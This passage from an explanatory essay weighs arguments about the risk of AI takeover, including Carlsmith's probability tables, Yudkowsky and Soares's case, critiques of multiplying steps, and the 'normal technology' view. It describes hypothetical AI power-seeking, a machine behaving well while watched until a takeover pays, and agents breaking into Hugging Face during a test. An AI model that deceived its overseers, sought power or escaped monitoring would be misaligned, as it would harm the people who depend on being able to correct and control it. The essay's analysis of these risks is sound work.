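Philosophers disagree about how far to take this. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all the expert marksmen miss. The prisoner would do well to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he could argue that there is nothing to explain, since he would hardly be around to wonder about it if they had hit him. In the same way, humanity's survival is probably some evidence that the danger was small.

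Dora can calculate how much difference the selection effect makes. If she treats her survival as evidence, she ends up at 42 percent, as before. If she takes her survival for granted and thinks any takeover would kill everyone, she learns nothing from the quiet years and stays at 50. If she takes it for granted but thinks only half of takeovers would kill everyone, she ends up at 46. The selection effect therefore changes her estimate by at most eight percentage points.

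It also applies only to extinction. A takeover that left people alive would have witnesses, and so would a failed attempt. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AI systems will fail in smaller ways before they fail catastrophically, for example by stealing money, seizing infrastructure or manipulating people on a large scale, and that people will contain some quite harmful cases. Events like these would show up in the record. There were hardly any before the incidents of 2026, but that is good evidence of safety only for years in which machines were capable of causing them, and the machines of earlier decades weren't.

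Even a record without near misses might mislead. Carlsmith points out that a machine with long-term goals could behave well for years after people started using it, because an open grab for power would not yet be worth the risk of being caught. People would then see no near misses until it was too late to prevent a takeover.

A warning can also look like a false alarm because people acted on it. Well-publicised accidents led countries such as the United States to build less nuclear power than they otherwise would have, and people have largely refrained from cloning human beings. Anyone who predicted a world full of clones was wrong, but perhaps only because others shared the worry. This can't explain the failure of takeover forecasts whose dates have passed, since nobody had built a machine that needed to be stopped.

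### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for near-certainty

An inside view judges a forecast by its argument and the causes specific to the case. One example is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on the dangers of AI for more than twenty years. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die.

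Engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing their rules, so nobody can tell what goals a finished system has by inspecting it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from this that its goals will be only loosely related to what its makers rewarded. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants, yet humans like sweet things, invent sweeteners with no calories and use contraception.

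Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with strange goals would have reason to kill people even if it didn't hate them. It would need energy and materials for its own purposes, and people would be in the way and might build a rival. They don't claim to know how it would win. A person who plays a top chess program can't predict its moves either, but can predict that it will win. They also argue that humanity would get only one try at controlling such a system. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one, and methods that worked on weaker systems might stop working on the first system able to kill everyone.

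Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast is conditional and has no date, so the missed dates of earlier forecasts don't count directly against it. They say the outcome is much easier to predict than the year. They also want governments to stop anyone from building the kind of machine they warn about, and if governments did so, the forecast would never be tested.

Serious critics dispute each step. The comparison with evolution leaves out an important difference that Carlsmith notes in discussing a similar argument: people control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans. He also observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate, so greater intelligence alone doesn't guarantee victory. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that several mathematical results,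 one of them by Soares and a colleague, face five challenges in establishing that AI would tend to seek power.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares argues that the main obstacle to a weapon that would let machines win is the quality of thinking needed to design it. His example is microscopic machines that spread into everyone's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. He also expects ability to rise in jumps. He argues that someone who gets 90 percent of the way to designing these microscopic machines doesn't have a weapon that is 90 percent as deadly, and that 100,000 hours of work by trained programmers can achieve things that a million hours of work by six-year-olds can't. Carlsmith replied that most technologies arrive in poor versions first. The first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and it took years before one could cross the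 Atlantic. He found the example of the six-year-olds more convincing.

The argument is good enough to justify a great deal of worry, but not near-certainty. If five independent steps each have a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 77 percent. Each step would need a 99 percent chance to bring the total to 95. The whole picture could also be wrong in a way nobody has spotted. Suppose someone would be 99 percent sure of disaster if the picture is right, but sees a 20 percent chance that it is wrong, and would then put the risk at 10 percent. That person should be 81 percent sure of disaster overall.

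Good had an ingenious argument for getting from a lizard's intelligence to a baby's, and Dreyfus had one for why digital computers couldn't cope with context. Both reasoned carefully about machines that didn't exist yet, and both missed something. It would be surprising if the latest such arguments were so much better that the chance of a hidden mistake had fallen to one or two percent. However, 81 percent is not comforting, and doubt about an argument isn't evidence for the opposite conclusion.

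### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith tried to avoid false certainty by giving each of his six premises a separate probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. These are his 2021 figures, with some of his reasons for doubt.

| By 2070 | Probability | Why it might not happen |
|---|---|---|
| People can build capable, planning AI systems that understand power | 65% | Progress may be too slow |
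| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Collections of specialised systems might do the same work |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking might go a long way |
| Some systems seek power and do $1 trillion of damage | 65% | People would probably have seen smaller failures and responded |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity loses power for good | 40% | $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina |
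| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The machines might create a good future |

The product is about 5 percent. Without the value judgement in the last line, it is 5.4 percent, the closest figure in his paper to a probability of takeover. The method's advantage is that readers who disagree with one number can change it and recalculate. If the third figure were 80 percent instead of 40, the product would double.

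Carlsmith didn't claim much precision. When he put low and high values into every step of his estimate, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. He also had two doubts from the outside view. His scenario felt like "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future are generally wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were also friends and colleagues who were already worried.

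Yudkowsky thinks the whole method is "doomed". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains why using a forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75 percent.

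A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the chances given for the later stages should have been higher. This is hard to imagine in advance. Arbital adds that people avoid giving very high probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the overall probability, and that they overlook ways to skip a stage. Trump, for example, never faced Silver's sixth stage, a fight for the nomination at the convention.

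The objection is fair, but the fault lies in the numbers people choose, not in multiplying them. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (Van Gelder, 2016) discusses the opposite error, failing to multiply at all. A thief with a 90 percent chance of opening each of ten independent locks has only a 35 percent chance of opening all ten, which is lower than most people would guess.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used ten steps to estimate a 0.4 percent chance that AI meeting a demanding definition would arrive by 2043. They checked their estimate for both of the errors that worry Yudkowsky and concluded that they had made neither, though they were judging their own work. They had assumed, for instance, that a world on its way to such AI would build chip factories much faster than the present one.

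Carlsmith also tried a shorter version with three premises, and this allows a direct comparison with Soares, who put his own numbers on it.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive dangerous ones | 35% | 95% |
| The dangerous ones disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| All three | About 5% | 77% |

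Carlsmith and Soares disagree almost entirely about what the machines would do and whether people could stop them, and forecast dates that have already passed don't help answer either question. Both men used the same three steps, so the number of steps can't explain the gap between their estimates. The date when the machines arrive can't explain it either. Once people can build them, Carlsmith's figures imply a 7 percent chance of catastrophe and Soares's imply 90 percent. If Carlsmith accepted Soares's 85 percent for the first step, his total would rise only to about 6 percent.

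*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that Carlsmith treats the catastrophe as requiring all of his conditions, while Soares treats it as something that any one of several failures could cause. If humanity has to get four things right and has a 70 percent chance with each, its chance of getting all four right is only 24 percent. But the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that this method can mislead too, because a pessimist can push the risk towards 100 percent by listing more things that have to go right, just as a sceptic can push it towards zero by listing more things that have to go wrong.

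### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the picture that Carlsmith and Soares share. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world slowly, over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They count both of those as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

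Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and changing how people and organisations work. A laboratory can make rapid progress while hospitals, banks and factories change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want proof that a system is safe. They also doubt that intelligence is what matters. In their view, humans are powerful because of their tools and institutions, and AI will be one more tool that adds to human power.

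For the same reason, they don't think safety depends on giving a machine perfect goals. Engineers already control unreliable systems by monitoring them, limiting their access and building in ways to shut them down. A takeover would require people to give great power to a machine that hadn't first proved reliable in smaller jobs. For example, a delivery robot that ran people over to save time would be withdrawn long before anyone put it in charge of a power grid.

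This is the most persuasive of the sceptical cases, because it explains why a takeover wouldn't happen instead of just observing that it hasn't. There is decent evidence for the claim that change will be slow. Sarma and colleagues report that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but a study of the Danish labour market found minimal effects up to early 2024. They also describe a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools while believing that the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools were from early 2025 and are already out of date, but the trial is still a useful warning that people can misjudge how much AI helps them.

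Slow adoption would protect less against a danger that begins inside an AI company. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems could speed up AI research in a laboratory before the rest of the economy had changed much. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test, so the break-in didn't depend on hospitals or banks adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this was an ordinary security failure that better monitoring and tighter limits would fix, and so far the laboratories have been able to shut such agents down. Their case depends on laboratories still being able to do so as the systems improve, and on companies being careful even when a competitor isn't.

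### How views of history drive both camps

Narayanan and Kapoor chose electricity as their comparison, while Yudkowsky and Soares chose evolution. Neither choice follows from any fact about AI. Fisher and Severini argue that much of the disagreement about AI's future is really about history. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and think three questions divide the two groups: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether progress will speed up, stay steady or stall.

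On the third question, they picture a race between new ideas and new bottlenecks, in which progress accelerates if ideas come faster and stalls if bottlenecks do. Kurzweil reads history as showing that ideas come faster. Economists who think bottlenecks may be coming faster can point to a 2020 study suggesting that research productivity was halving about every 13 years, so that discoveries took more and more effort.

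People have made bad forecasts both by assuming that growth would keep accelerating and by assuming that it would soon level off. Henry Adams, an American historian, noticed that coal production kept doubling and worked out a general law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, one of Kurzweil's main critics, believes that growth follows S-shaped curves that flatten out. He fitted one to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of people. Use in the United States is now around 92 percent. Neither man had a reliable way to tell from the curve itself whether growth was about to slow.

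Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry the heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that machine intelligence is possible, that history has a stable pattern and that progress will remain exponential. That is a fair standard for anyone who says a transformation is inevitable, but too demanding for someone who sees a 5 or 10 percent risk of takeover. A person can take a risk seriously without proving it will happen, and progress would only have to continue until machines were capable enough to take over, not stay exponential for ever. Sceptics who are sure there is no risk have a burden too, because they need to know that progress will stop short of that point or that people will stay in control beyond it.

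Temperament also explains some of the disagreement. Geoffrey Hinton has said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in mood, and that he worries about extinction because he is "mildly depressed".

AI forecasts also differ from weather forecasts because they can affect the result. Fisher and Severini warn that companies and governments that believe powerful AI is inevitable have a strong reason to build it before their rivals do, and that if it arrives, it will be largely because enough of them believed it was inevitable. A warning of takeover can have the same effect if its readers conclude only that the machines will be powerful. It can also lead them to slow development, and the forecast may then fail because people listened to it.
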